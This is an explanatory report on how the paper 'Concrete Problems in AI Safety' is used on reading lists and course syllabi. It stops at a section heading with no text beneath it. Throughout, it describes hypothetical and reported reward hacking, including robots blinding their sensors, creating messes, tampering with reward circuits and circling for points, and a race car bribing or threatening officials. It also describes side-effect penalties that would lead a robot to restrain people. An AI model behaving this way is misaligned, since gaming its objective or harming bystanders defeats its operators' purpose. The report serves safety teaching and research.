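# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on reading lists and course syllabi

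## What is the paper, and what made it usable as teaching material?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data or from trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Six researchers posted it online on 21 June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group; Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University; Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley; and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory about six months old. The 29-page paper contains no new theorems or experimental results. It sets out five research problems, reviews earlier work on them and suggests what to try next. It soon appeared on reading lists for people entering AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from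 causing harm. Ten years later, course organisers still have to decide whether to include it and how early to assign it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of a real AI system. This excludes deliberate harm, such as a criminal training a program to break into websites, and attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a face-recognition system. Amodei and colleagues list such topics near the end, along with privacy, fairness, transparency and economic policy, and give a few references for each.

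"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. A machine learning system is trained to score highly on an objective function, a formula that rates its behaviour. In side effects and reward hacking, the formula is wrong, so behaviour nobody wanted can score highly. In scalable oversight, the formula is right but impractical to evaluate often. In the other two problems, the formula is right and can be evaluated often enough, but the learning process causes accidents because the system acts before it has learned enough (safe exploration) or meets conditions unlike those it learned from (distributional shift). In a podcast interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that he found it useful to start with these categories before going into the problems. The abstract uses "scalable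 supervision" where the body uses "scalable oversight", which matters to anyone searching for the term.

### Five problems and one robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it loses no reward by knocking over a vase in its way. This is a negative side effect, which arises because an objective mentions only a few things in a large environment and implicitly gives everything else a value of zero.

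In reward hacking, the robot satisfies the formula for its reward but defeats the purpose. If it earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can turn off its vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. Amodei later described a real case in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. OpenAI had trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race.

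"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that cases of reward hacking have common causes, and names six, rather than treating each case as one designer's mistake that a better formula would fix. An office-cleaning robot illustrates some of them. The robot perceives the room imperfectly, so its designers must reward what it perceives instead of what is there. A measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions can also stop tracking it under pressure. For example, bleach consumption may be a fair proxy for cleaning until the robot is scored on it and pours bleach down the drain. And the reward has to be computed in a physical sensor or circuit, which a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with. If the paper is right, reward hacking is a research topic, and more care by individual designers won't fully solve it.

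Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when the correct objective takes too long to evaluate regularly. The designers of a cleaning robot want to know how happy the user would be after a few hours spent inspecting the office. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, which match the real aim imperfectly. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei used the example of a concert ticket lying on the floor, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but valuable if it is tomorrow. Nobody would buy a robot that asks about every object. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposes studying agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and must work out from those which of the quicker signals they can rely on, and when.

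The last two problems can arise even when a robot's objective is correct. One occurs during learning, when the robot must try new actions, and one of them may be putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often prevent such disasters with fixed rules, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. The authors point out that this works only where designers can list the possible disasters in advance. The other problem, distributional shift, arises after training, when a robot that learned on factory floors uses harsh chemicals in an office, or meets a pet for the first time and washes it with soap. The authors want a system to perform well often in the new setting and to recognise when it is performing badly. They emphasise the second because speech recognisers some of them had worked on were highly confident in their wrong transcriptions of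 noisy recordings.

### Side effects, worked through

The side-effects problem is the best lesson in the paper because a student can propose a fix, see it fail and repair it, with no math beyond subtraction.

Suppose the robot earns ten points for delivering the box. An obvious fix is to subtract d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the state of the office after i steps, sᵢ, and its state at the start, s₀. For illustration, the distance here is the number of objects that are no longer as the robot found them, at one point each. Driving straight through the vase then scores 10 − 2 = 8, because both the box and the vase have changed. Going round the vase scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot goes round without anyone having to write a rule about vases.

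Now a worker comes in and opens a window. The office is one object further from its starting state, so the robot's score drops from 9 to 8, although the robot did nothing. It can regain the point by shutting the window, or do better under this measure by keeping the worker out in the first place. Amodei and colleagues describe the measure as very naive because the formula doesn't record who caused a change. An agent that maximises it will therefore work against every change, including the ordinary course of events and the actions of other people.

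The natural fix is to compare the office with how it would have been if the robot had followed some passive policy, such as standing still with its motors off, rather than with how it was before. This leaves only the differences that the robot itself made. The worker would have opened the window in that case too, so the robot no longer loses a point for the open window, but it now loses one for shutting it.

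The penalty also depends on when the standing still begins. If it begins at the start of the task, anything the robot achieves counts as a departure from the imagined world, and the robot may reduce its penalty by undoing the achievement afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a later attempt to make such penalties work, calls this "offsetting". For example, a robot rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

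A side-effect penalty could compare what the robot does with what would happen if it stopped acting now, in the middle of the job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. Cutting the motors drops the box, which is hardly passive. Because the box would fall on whatever is underneath if the robot stopped, the penalty for actually dropping it there is zero. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* concedes that its own baseline has the same fault, since the agent is not penalized for damage that inaction would also have caused. For a car, a better definition of doing nothing would be to keep following the road. But writing that definition requires knowledge of roads, and a general penalty was attractive because it would spare designers from supplying such knowledge for each task.

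A class that gets this far will find further problems. The amount of change measured depends on how the designer describes the state, so a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as an unending series of changes. The designer could instead penalise the agent's power to cause change, but a naive version of this rewards the robot for smashing the vase at once, since it could not then smash it later. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers learning the penalty from many different tasks, because the damage an agent can do varies less than the tasks themselves.

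These problems are still current. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the worry about agents changing the world in ways nobody asked for has had several names, and that for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly raised it when testing a system and seldom when training one.

### What suited it to a classroom

The paper's most obvious advantage as teaching material is its example of a cleaning robot. Readers who picture the robot can follow all five problems and come up with new failures on their own, which is a fair test of whether they have understood the problems. The example is also undramatic, and readers can agree on what the robot shouldn't do without having a view on machine consciousness.

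"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its roughly 170 references by problem, so a student can go straight from an idea to the technical work on it. The coverage is uneven, though. The paper calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems and refers the reader to existing surveys instead of adding another. It covers distributional shift in much more depth and at a more advanced level. One approach it describes assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes. This approach weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of how common it is in the new setting to how common it was in the old. The paper warns that the resulting estimates become useless when the two settings are far apart, and goes on to tools from econometrics. A student who has taken a statistics course can manage this, but someone drawn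 in by the vase example probably cannot, so a teacher of beginners would do well to assign only part of the paper.

The paper also proposes experiments for each problem, several of them small enough for a student project. For side effects, it suggests a toy world in which an agent must move a block past a collection of vases, with the obstacles rearranged each time so that the agent cannot memorise a route. For scalable oversight, it starts with standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and asks whether an agent can learn nearly as fast when it sees its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts. If that works, the next step is Atari games, and then a task with human feedback. For distributional shift, the challenge is to build a speech recogniser that gives sensible confidence levels on noisy or accented speech, even where its transcriptions are poor. In 2016, a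 newcomer with a computer and some programming skill could take up one of these experiments.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably widened its audience most by leaving out superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Public argument about AI risk at the time centred on that idea and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can make discussion needlessly speculative. In their survey of related work, they put Bostrom and institutes that shared his concerns under the heading "Futurist Community" and credited them with some of the ideas, but described their own focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems". A lecturer could therefore assign the paper to sceptical students, who had only to accept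 that badly specified software misbehaves.

The authors had not dismissed the larger worry. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei told Baum he thought Bostrom's scenarios would arise from the same five problems in a system more powerful than humans. He described the plan to Wiblin as a thread from the short term to the long term. A photo program that labels people offensively because it has seen too few dark-skinned faces has the same fault as a future general intelligence that learned in a simulation and then starts work in the real world. Amodei admitted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems the list does not cover, and that work on today's systems might not carry over to them. Later critics have pressed both points.

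### Why the authors wrote it, and how they launched it

Amodei's account from August 2016 is the earliest. He had looked for research on the failures that worried him and found a fair amount, but it was scattered. Papers on different problems did not refer to one another, many covered only one application, and much of the work predated the recent advances in neural networks. He also found the warnings about smarter-than-human AI from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote from outside machine learning, thought-provoking but of little help to a researcher who wanted to know how present systems go wrong. The paper was meant to fill what he called the "middle space" between this research and these warnings, half as a review and half as an agenda.

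A year later, he spoke more bluntly to Wiblin about both camps. He said the existing safety discussion had not seemed actionable to him, and that his colleagues in machine learning largely believed the subject was about malevolent machines rising up against their makers, or feared that talk of safety would encourage that belief. Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah helped start after the paper came out, released a conversation among its co-founders in December 2024. In it, one speaker called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The speaker said the aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to put credible names from several institutions on the list. The speaker remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

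These accounts are compatible, but the last one, though given eight years later, explains more about why the paper is used in teaching. The authors chose the problems partly because people were likely to agree on them, and a text that almost nobody in the field objects to is easy to assign. This also means the five problems were never a considered ranking of what matters most. The same speaker said that they were "not really the right problems", and that the exercise was important for building consensus.

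Google and OpenAI pitched the paper to different audiences in their announcements. In Google's, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and presented the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". In OpenAI's, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman, one of the laboratory's founders, addressed a doubt they had heard from machine learning researchers about how much safety research could be done yet. They called the problems very practical and hoped the paper would inspire more people to work on them.

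Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, told readers of the Future of Life Institute that the paper was a milestone and that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. The institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and its readers already believed in the long-term danger. When it released an interview with Amodei that summer, it added a glossary for listeners new to AI, an early sign that people saw the paper as a starting point for beginners.

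The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also praised the paper early on, highly recommending it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda", although the authors had classed MIRI among the futurists. Much of this early praise came from people and organisations with ties to the authors. Open Philanthropy disclosed that four of them were its friends and technical advisers. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Krakovna for detailed comments on a draft and note that a Future of Life Institute grant programme supported Christiano.

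People with no stake in the paper provide better evidence that its tone worked. According to Conn's transcript, Amodei told Baum that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly argued against long-term fears about AI, had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Some of the press was merely amused by how dull the paper seemed, which was no drawback for a text that students would be assigned. Engadget ran the headline *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016), and Gizmodo's *Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov's* feigned surprise that the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot over a superintelligence bent on enslaving humanity.

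### Five places on a list

A simple count of the lists that include the paper would not distinguish a list that opens with it from one that puts it in an appendix. This report therefore separates five roles the paper can have on a list. The roles describe what an organiser asked readers to do, and readers may have done less.

- First reading: the organiser assigns the paper at the start, before any other safety material. A list in no particular order has no first reading, even if the paper happens to stand at the top.
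- Core reading later on: every participant is expected to read it, or a stated part of it, but other safety texts come earlier.
- Optional reading: the organiser offers it to those who want more, under a heading such as "further reading", and the course makes sense without it.
- Mentioned but not assigned: the paper turns up in a lecture, a footnote or another assigned text, and nobody has to open it.
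- Absent: the paper does not appear at all. This is informative only for a list that covers technical AI safety and dates from after June 2016.

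## How did the early reading lists and career guides place it?

The first career guide to include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), which dates from August 2016, two months after the paper's release. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who later joined Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote it for 80,000 Hours. The guide was for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people from other fields who were thinking of moving into AI safety. Leike had both groups start with textbooks rather than the paper.

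Leike's reading list covers machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), deep learning (training large neural networks), classical AI, game theory and philosophy. He then lists logic and theoretical computer science as more remote subjects. He gives chapter numbers for most of these, such as chapters 1 to 17 of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, and advises doing plenty of exercises.

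The paper comes up further down the page, in the advice on doctorates. Leike tells students to do a PhD in machine learning or a related subject, build expertise first, and turn to safety once they feel comfortable, perhaps in their last year or two. He then lists four sources of research problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the first. The other three are two research agendas from MIRI and a survey of research priorities by Russell and others. The list is not in alphabetical or date order, so Leike may have put the paper first on purpose, though he gives no reason.

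A student who followed this plan would read the paper late in a doctorate, as optional reading, while looking for something to work on. This is a sensible use of the paper, since it proposes experiments for each of its problems. 80,000 Hours later edited the page to add a link to a bibliography that did not exist in August 2016, so the four sources may not all have been there from the beginning.

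### Machine learning first

Leike's order of study matched what the laboratories wanted. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that plenty of people in the AI community cared about safety, but there was a shortage of people who were very good at machine learning. He wanted even safety researchers who did not use machine learning to know it well, so that they understood the approach they were rejecting.

Wiblin asked Amodei what a 17-year-old should start reading. Amodei recommended DeepMind's 2013 work on deep Q-learning, a method that learned to play Atari games from the screen, then some newer reinforcement learning algorithms and whatever people were discussing on Reddit's machine learning forum. He suggested that the teenager try to reproduce the results at home on a graphics processor costing about a thousand dollars. He did not mention his own paper. His advice for people in their mid-twenties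 with a quantitative degree was much the same. He said building models would be more than half of the job, so trying it at home was a cheap way to find out whether they were any good at it and enjoyed it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came up again when Wiblin asked about the kinds of job available. Amodei recommended his paper for its references, offering "a lot of the papers we cite" as good examples of technical safety work.

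80,000 Hours listed the paper in the notes to that episode, under a heading for articles and other media discussed in the show, along with a link to Amodei's earlier interview for the Future of Life Institute. The heading covers anything that came up in conversation, so this counts as a mention rather than an assignment. The same is true of Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, whose notes also include the paper and the interview link.

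Leike disagreed with Amodei about how to test one's aptitude, putting less weight on implementing models quickly and more on having ideas, explaining them clearly and getting obsessed with questions nobody can answer. But he agreed about what to learn first. In his experience, people were too eager to get into safety research and spent too little time building their skills, and those who became independent researchers early tended not to do well.

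His own account of the open questions nonetheless followed the paper closely. He asked how an agent can explore safely and how it can earn its reward without unnecessary side effects, and he described how a reward learned from human feedback had gone wrong under distributional shift. These are three of the paper's five problems, under almost the same names, so listeners could learn its vocabulary without reading it. Wiblin also advised anyone who had missed the Amodei episode to hear it first, because it explained the broader issue. That episode, a long conversation in which Amodei explained the paper himself, served this audience much as a first reading would.

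OpenAI followed the same order of study in *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course released on 8 November 2018. The course teaches deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks. According to its *Introduction*, one of the questions OpenAI heard most often was how to get started in AI safety. OpenAI recommended studying deep learning and deep reinforcement learning because it expected that powerful AI would depend on them and that safety methods would have to work with them. The course offered code, exercises, an essay on becoming a researcher and a list of papers.

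That list, OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL*, has 105 entries, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is number 81. Number 1 is the Atari paper that Amodei had recommended to the 17-year-old. Safety is the tenth of thirteen sections, after topics such as memory, exploration and training on many machines at once. The list is clearly not an introduction to AI safety. OpenAI did not ask students to read all 80 papers before "Concrete Problems", and probably few did.

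The paper is the first of six entries in the safety section. OpenAI credits it with a taxonomy of safety problems, calls it "an important jumping-off point for future research" and adds, "We need to solve these!" The other five entries each introduce an algorithm. In one, an agent learns what to aim for from a person's choices between pairs of video clips. Amodei had described this work to Wiblin as progress on reward hacking and oversight. Another deals with safe exploration when an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions. The section thus presents the problems first and then attempts to solve some of them, so a student who had just learned to code such algorithms could see where to contribute.

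OpenAI was not a neutral judge of the paper, since three of the six authors, Amodei, Christiano and Schulman, worked there by 2017. But OpenAI's list had to serve people who wanted to learn reinforcement learning for any reason, and for some of them "Concrete Problems" would have been the first safety paper they came across.

### A top rating, under "Robustness"

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in August 2016 and soon had a much larger list, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*. MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported that MIRI had joined a number of AI safety researchers in compiling it. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the list to about the same month. An archived copy fits that date, since its newest entries are from 2016.

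The bibliography has roughly 200 entries in fourteen categories. CHAI gave entries a priority from (1), the highest, to (5), and readers could set a threshold to hide less important ones. The priorities rank importance, not reading order, and CHAI warned that the categories were not a hierarchy and might overlap, so the list has no first reading in the strict sense.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a (1), which it shares with only 23 other entries. Nine of those teach general AI and machine learning. They include Andrew Ng's lecture notes and video course, both halves of the textbook *Deep Learning*, and a 2012 paper on image recognition that CHAI calls seminal. The remaining fourteen are a mixed company:

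- three broad works, namely Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (all but a few chapters), a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, and a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing;
- three blog posts by Christiano about how to give AI systems the right goals;
- a MIRI paper on reasoning with limited computing power, and one by Berkeley researchers on robots that learn what a person wants by cooperating with them;
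- two papers on making neural networks and other models easier to interpret, and a book on teaching robots ethics;
- three more works in the same category as the paper, which include a survey of safe reinforcement learning and the 2013 study that found neural networks could give very different answers for nearly identical images.

Christiano wrote or co-wrote four of the 24, more than anyone else. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes twentieth on the page when everything below (1) is hidden.

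CHAI filed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" under "Robustness" rather than "Broad Perspectives", its category for overviews of the whole subject, which included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Turing. The choice seems odd for a paper that surveys five problems, though less so given how broadly CHAI defined "Robustness". The category covers systems that must withstand shifting environments, badly specified goals and faulty implementations, which includes distributional shift and much of side effects and reward hacking.

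But "Reward Engineering" would have suited reward hacking better. CHAI introduces that category with a cleaning robot that reprograms its own sensors to show a spotless house, and uses the term "reward hacking". Scalable oversight would also have fitted there, or under "Interactive AI", the category for systems that people supervise as they work. CHAI listed some works under two categories. It put a paper on agents that humans can safely interrupt under both "Robustness" and "Corrigibility", its category for systems that accept being corrected or switched off, and a paper on formally verifying AI systems under both "Robustness" and "Broad Perspectives". It did not do the same for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The compilers seem to have regarded it as important technical work for people who already knew why the subject mattered.

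The neighbouring entry on the list supports this reading. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor et al. (2016), is one of the two MIRI agendas that Leike had named alongside *Concrete Problems*. It describes eight research areas for keeping learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent. Two of them, impact measures and informed oversight, overlap heavily with side effects and scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems*. CHAI gave both papers a (1) and described each as a set of open problems, five in *Concrete Problems* and eight in the MIRI paper. A reader would have taken them for two agendas of equal standing, one from machine learning researchers and one from MIRI.

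The compilers did not simply promote their own work. MIRI helped with the list, but its older and better-known agenda, on the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents, got only a (2). So did the survey of research priorities that Russell, the head of CHAI, wrote with two colleagues. The (1) for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is therefore more impressive than a friendly mention in a newsletter.

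### An overview, and a place to look things up

Victoria Krakovna's list, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016), was shorter and more welcoming to beginners. She wanted to get people up to speed on the main ideas in the field, and chose items for their relevance or brevity. The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated 29 February 2016, nearly four months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, yet it includes the paper and several works from 2017. The version on her own blog (Krakovna, 2017) is dated 19 October 2017, which is a better guide to when she gave the paper its current place on the list.

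The paper appears twice. It is the second of eight "Technical overviews", with a note that the accident risks it covers apply both to current systems and to more advanced future ones. Krakovna ordered the overviews from newest to oldest, from a 2017 edition of a MIRI agenda to a 2007 essay, so the paper's position reflects its date and not her opinion of it.

Krakovna's list opens with ten items under "Motivation", placed before the overviews. Four are for a popular audience and six for a more technical one. The popular items begin with a *New York Times* article, soon followed by Tim Urban's long illustrated essay about the AI revolution. The technical items begin with a talk by Russell on why AI researchers should think about safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not the first reading for either group of newcomers, and it could not easily have been, since it leaves out the argument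 about superintelligence.

Krakovna mentioned the paper a second time in a note near the end. She had left out areas she considered less neglected, naming safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system) and interpretability. Like Amodei, she used the paper as a guide to other work, sending readers to it or to CHAI's bibliography for "extensive references" on these areas.

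"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions interpretability only briefly, among related topics. CHAI's bibliography listed more than two dozen works on the subject, so it was a better starting point for readers interested in interpretability.

Krakovna listed the research itself for the areas she thought more neglected. The first item under "Scalable oversight", a heading that uses the paper's own term, is the study in which people compared video clips, with Christiano, Leike and Amodei among its authors. Under reward gaming she included OpenAI's account of the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points. Little more than a year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, a newcomer could already go straight to experiments on these problems without reading the agenda first.

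### How one list led to another

A newcomer who found one of these pages would soon have found the others. Krakovna linked to CHAI's bibliography and suggested Leike's syllabus to anyone who wanted to go into AI safety research. In a note above Leike's reading list, 80,000 Hours recommended CHAI's bibliography instead, as more comprehensive and up to date.

These referrals made the paper less prominent to newcomers. Leike's page listed it first among four sources of problems. CHAI listed it as one of 24 highest-priority works, well down a long page and under a heading that a beginner might not open. Nobody had decided to demote it; 80,000 Hours wanted to offer a better list of textbooks and background reading, and that list happened to place the paper lower. Leike's four sources remained further down the original page.

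For its Beneficial AI 2017 meeting, the Future of Life Institute prepared a survey of research topics that borrowed heavily from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and from MIRI's agendas. Readers of the survey therefore encountered some of the paper's ideas indirectly, alongside questions in decision theory and ethics that the paper did not address.

Krakovna later added a pointer to a newer page of resources, and in April 2024 80,000 Hours put a notice at the top of Leike's syllabus saying that the field had progressed substantially since 2016 and directing readers to newer courses and collections. But *Self study*, a more recent online directory of courses and reading lists, includes CHAI's bibliography and Krakovna's resources alongside newer curricula. People who follow those links may not realise how old some of the advice is.

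The cross-references also show that the lists had overlapping contributors, so they shouldn't be counted as separate endorsements. Krakovna had commented on a draft of the paper, contributed to Leike's syllabus and then linked to it from her own list. Leike worked with Amodei and Christiano on learning from human preferences. MIRI helped to compile CHAI's bibliography, which also gave its highest rating to two of MIRI's own papers. The field was small in 2016, and the people who knew its literature were bound to know each other. Their agreement is good evidence that insiders valued the paper, but weaker evidence that anyone outside the circle had looked at the alternatives and chosen this one.

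### Was it the standard first reading?

The warmest recommendation to beginners came from Sodhani (2018), in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute titled *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Sodhani called the paper "an excellent introduction to some of the problems researchers face" in developing AI, and one of the most important pieces on AI safety. The post's web address suggests that it is from 2016, but the later date must be right, because the post is dated 27 June 2018 and opens by noting that nearly two years had passed since the paper's release. The paper was therefore still being recommended well after its launch publicity.

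Sodhani explained the five problems in plain language, without formulas. Distributional shift, the hardest part of the paper, was reduced to a single paragraph in which an employee brings a plant to the office and the robot, never having seen one, throws it away as rubbish. A beginner could read the whole post in one short sitting, and for many people it was probably a better first reading than the paper. But Sodhani did not assign the paper to anyone or compare it with other introductions. An introduction to "some of the problems" is also narrower than an introduction to the field.

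"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can fairly be called standard if that means anyone compiling a serious list of technical safety work would include it. Leike, CHAI, Krakovna and OpenAI all listed it within two and a half years of its release, and CHAI, the only one of the four to use ratings, gave it the highest.

The claim that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came first is harder to defend, because none of the four lists told a newcomer to read it before anything else. Its place depended on how a reader came to the field. Leike and OpenAI put the paper at the start of their safety research material, but only after a great deal of machine learning, so it could well have been the first safety text on the list for a student who followed that route. Someone still wondering whether AI was dangerous would have received other advice, since CHAI's broad overviews favoured Bostrom and Yudkowsky,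 and Krakovna began with journalism, essays and talks.

Readers did not have to follow the order. An undergraduate using Leike's syllabus could have skipped the seventeen chapters of Russell and Norvig and gone straight to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Many students would choose the 29-page paper, with its example of a cleaning robot, over the textbook chapters.

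## What do university courses use it for?

University instructors have mostly used "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in courses that don't focus on AI safety. A lecturer at Simon Fraser University in Canada built one lecture of a general AI course on it, and a casebook for law students lists it as required reading. Courses on AI safety or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) didn't become common until about 2023, and the paper is hard to find on their reading lists.

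The thirteen courses compared here came from web searches for AI safety courses and for course pages that name the paper. They are not a random sample, because searching for the paper's title favours courses that use it, and many universities keep their syllabi behind a login. All but one of the courses are North American. A fourteenth page, *AI Safety Seminar* (2025), places the paper right after the introductory class, but it is not counted because it is an unfilled template with a placeholder for the instructor's name.

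### One lecture in detail

The Simon Fraser University course, CMPT 310, has a lecture on AI safety, with undated notes titled *Concrete AI Safety Problems*. The lecturer begins by explaining that many examples of AI safety involve systems far smarter than people, such as an agent told to make paper clips that kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. These ideas seem "more science-fiction than science" to many people, the lecturer says, but the lecture neither defends them nor argues against them. It then uses the paper as a guide to "real safety problems that arise in actual AI systems that exist today".

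This goes further than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which leaves out superintelligence without dismissing it. Olah announced the paper's five problems as "forward thinking, long-term research" questions. A student who knew only the lecture could easily assume the paper is sceptical about the larger danger. The contrast with science fiction is also weaker than it sounds, because the main example in both the paper and the lecture is an imaginary robot.

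The lecturer keeps the robot and gives a one-line example of each of the five problems. For scalable oversight, the robot must throw out sweet wrappers but set aside a phone or an earring, without bothering anyone with questions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about machine learning systems, but to suit a general AI course, the lecturer covers any agent whose behaviour can be described as maximising a numerical score. The agent need not contain such a score and could run purely on logic.

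Students can use the scores to calculate which behavior earns a robot the most points. In one example, a vacuuming robot loses 100 points for seeing dirt and gains 120 for cleaning it up. The lecturer warns that it might put a bucket over its head to avoid the penalty. Seeing a mess once and cleaning it earns 120 − 100 = 20 points, while hiding earns nothing. Hiding is better if the robot loses the 100 points twice before it reaches the mess, because it would then have −80 points even after cleaning. But if it can make new messes and clean each one after a single look, it gains 20 points every time. The notes don't work through these cases, though they describe a similar robot that sucks up dirt, dumps it out and sucks it up again.

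The lesson on side effects starts one step before the paper does, with a penalty for one specific accident. A robot earns 100 points for picking up a box and 100 for taking it to a storage room, and the lecturer first tries subtracting ten points if it breaks a vase on the way. The careless route then earns 190 points and the careful one 200. This works for the vase, but the next obstacle might be a window, a phone or a baby, and nobody can write a penalty for everything a robot might encounter.

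The lecturer reaches the paper's own starting point, a general penalty for changing the environment, only after this. In the lecturer's example of what can go wrong, a robot restrains the people in the room because people who can't move change fewer things. The lecturer then gives the paper's fix, which is to compare the robot's plan with doing nothing, and stops after raising the difficulty of defining "doing nothing".

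The lecture loses some of the paper's points by shortening them. The lecturer presents limiting the robot's control over its environment as a way to make side effects less likely, but omits the paper's warning that a crude version of this could reward smashing the vase. The lecturer also misstates another proposal. Amodei and colleagues suggested an agent that is unsure what its true reward is and assumes that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. The lecturer instead describes adding some randomness to the agent's rewards in the hope of making it cautious. Random noise that averages zero would not do that, because an agent that maximises its expected score would keep choosing the same actions.

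The lecturer covers about half of the paper's suggested remedies for reward hacking, including a cap on the reward and "trip wires" that alert people to odd behaviour. In the examples, which suit computing students, a robot discovers that certain unusual movements trigger a bug in its software and raise its score, and an autonomous race car wins by threatening or bribing the officials. The lecturer covers safe exploration almost completely, and compares planning for the worst outcome with how computer scientists judge an algorithm by its worst case.

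The lecturer gives only one-line examples of scalable oversight and distributional shift and refers curious students to the paper. Leaving out distributional shift is reasonable in a general course because it involves heavier statistics. But scalable oversight is no harder than the topics the lecturer kept, and it is the one that later courses teach most often.

The lecture also leaves out the references and the proposed experiments, so students learn how a robot can go wrong but get little idea of how a researcher would start working on the problem. Under the classification used for the early lists, the paper is only optional reading here, which understates its role, since nearly everything in the lecture comes from it.

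### The same paper on a software engineer's slides

Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* is a course on building software products that contain machine learning. For the safety lecture in autumn 2022, the instructors assigned a 2020 paper by Mohseni and others on practical safety measures for self-driving vehicles. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on a slide headed "AI Safety" but did not assign it.

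The slides that follow nonetheless cover all five problems, in engineering terms. They replace the paper's example of a robot breaking a vase with a transport robot that scratches the furniture. Another example is a social media service that maximises clicks and makes teenagers depressed. The slides call distributional shift "drift", a gradual change in the data a product receives. For scalable oversight, the instructors suggest inferring users' satisfaction from telemetry, the usage data that a product sends back to its makers.

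Reward hacking gets the most space. The examples include a program that paused Tetris indefinitely so that it could not lose, and the boat that Amodei had described to Wiblin. Three of the causes on the slides (partially observed goals, abstract rewards and feedback loops) come from the paper's list of six. The instructors then present alignment as a problem for requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do and whom it might affect. They add that better requirements are unlikely to be the whole solution.

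On a slide about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), the instructors cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from unaligned AI within a century. They themselves consider alignment "not a real concern for the kind of ML-enabled products" the course covers. A later part, headed "Reality-Based Safety", deals with analysing hazards, adding backup components and meeting industry standards.

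The Simon Fraser lecturer used the paper to get away from speculation, but the Carnegie Mellon instructors grouped it with the speculation before moving on to what they considered real safety. The Carnegie Mellon instructors also disagree with its framing, because they think only a whole system in its surroundings can be safe or unsafe, and they treat a model's robustness as a matter of reliability. A reliable part can still cause harm, as when a stronger gas tank makes a rare explosion worse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses faults in the objective and the learning process, with much less on the brakes, backup sensors and human procedures around a model.

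### Law and policy students get more of it

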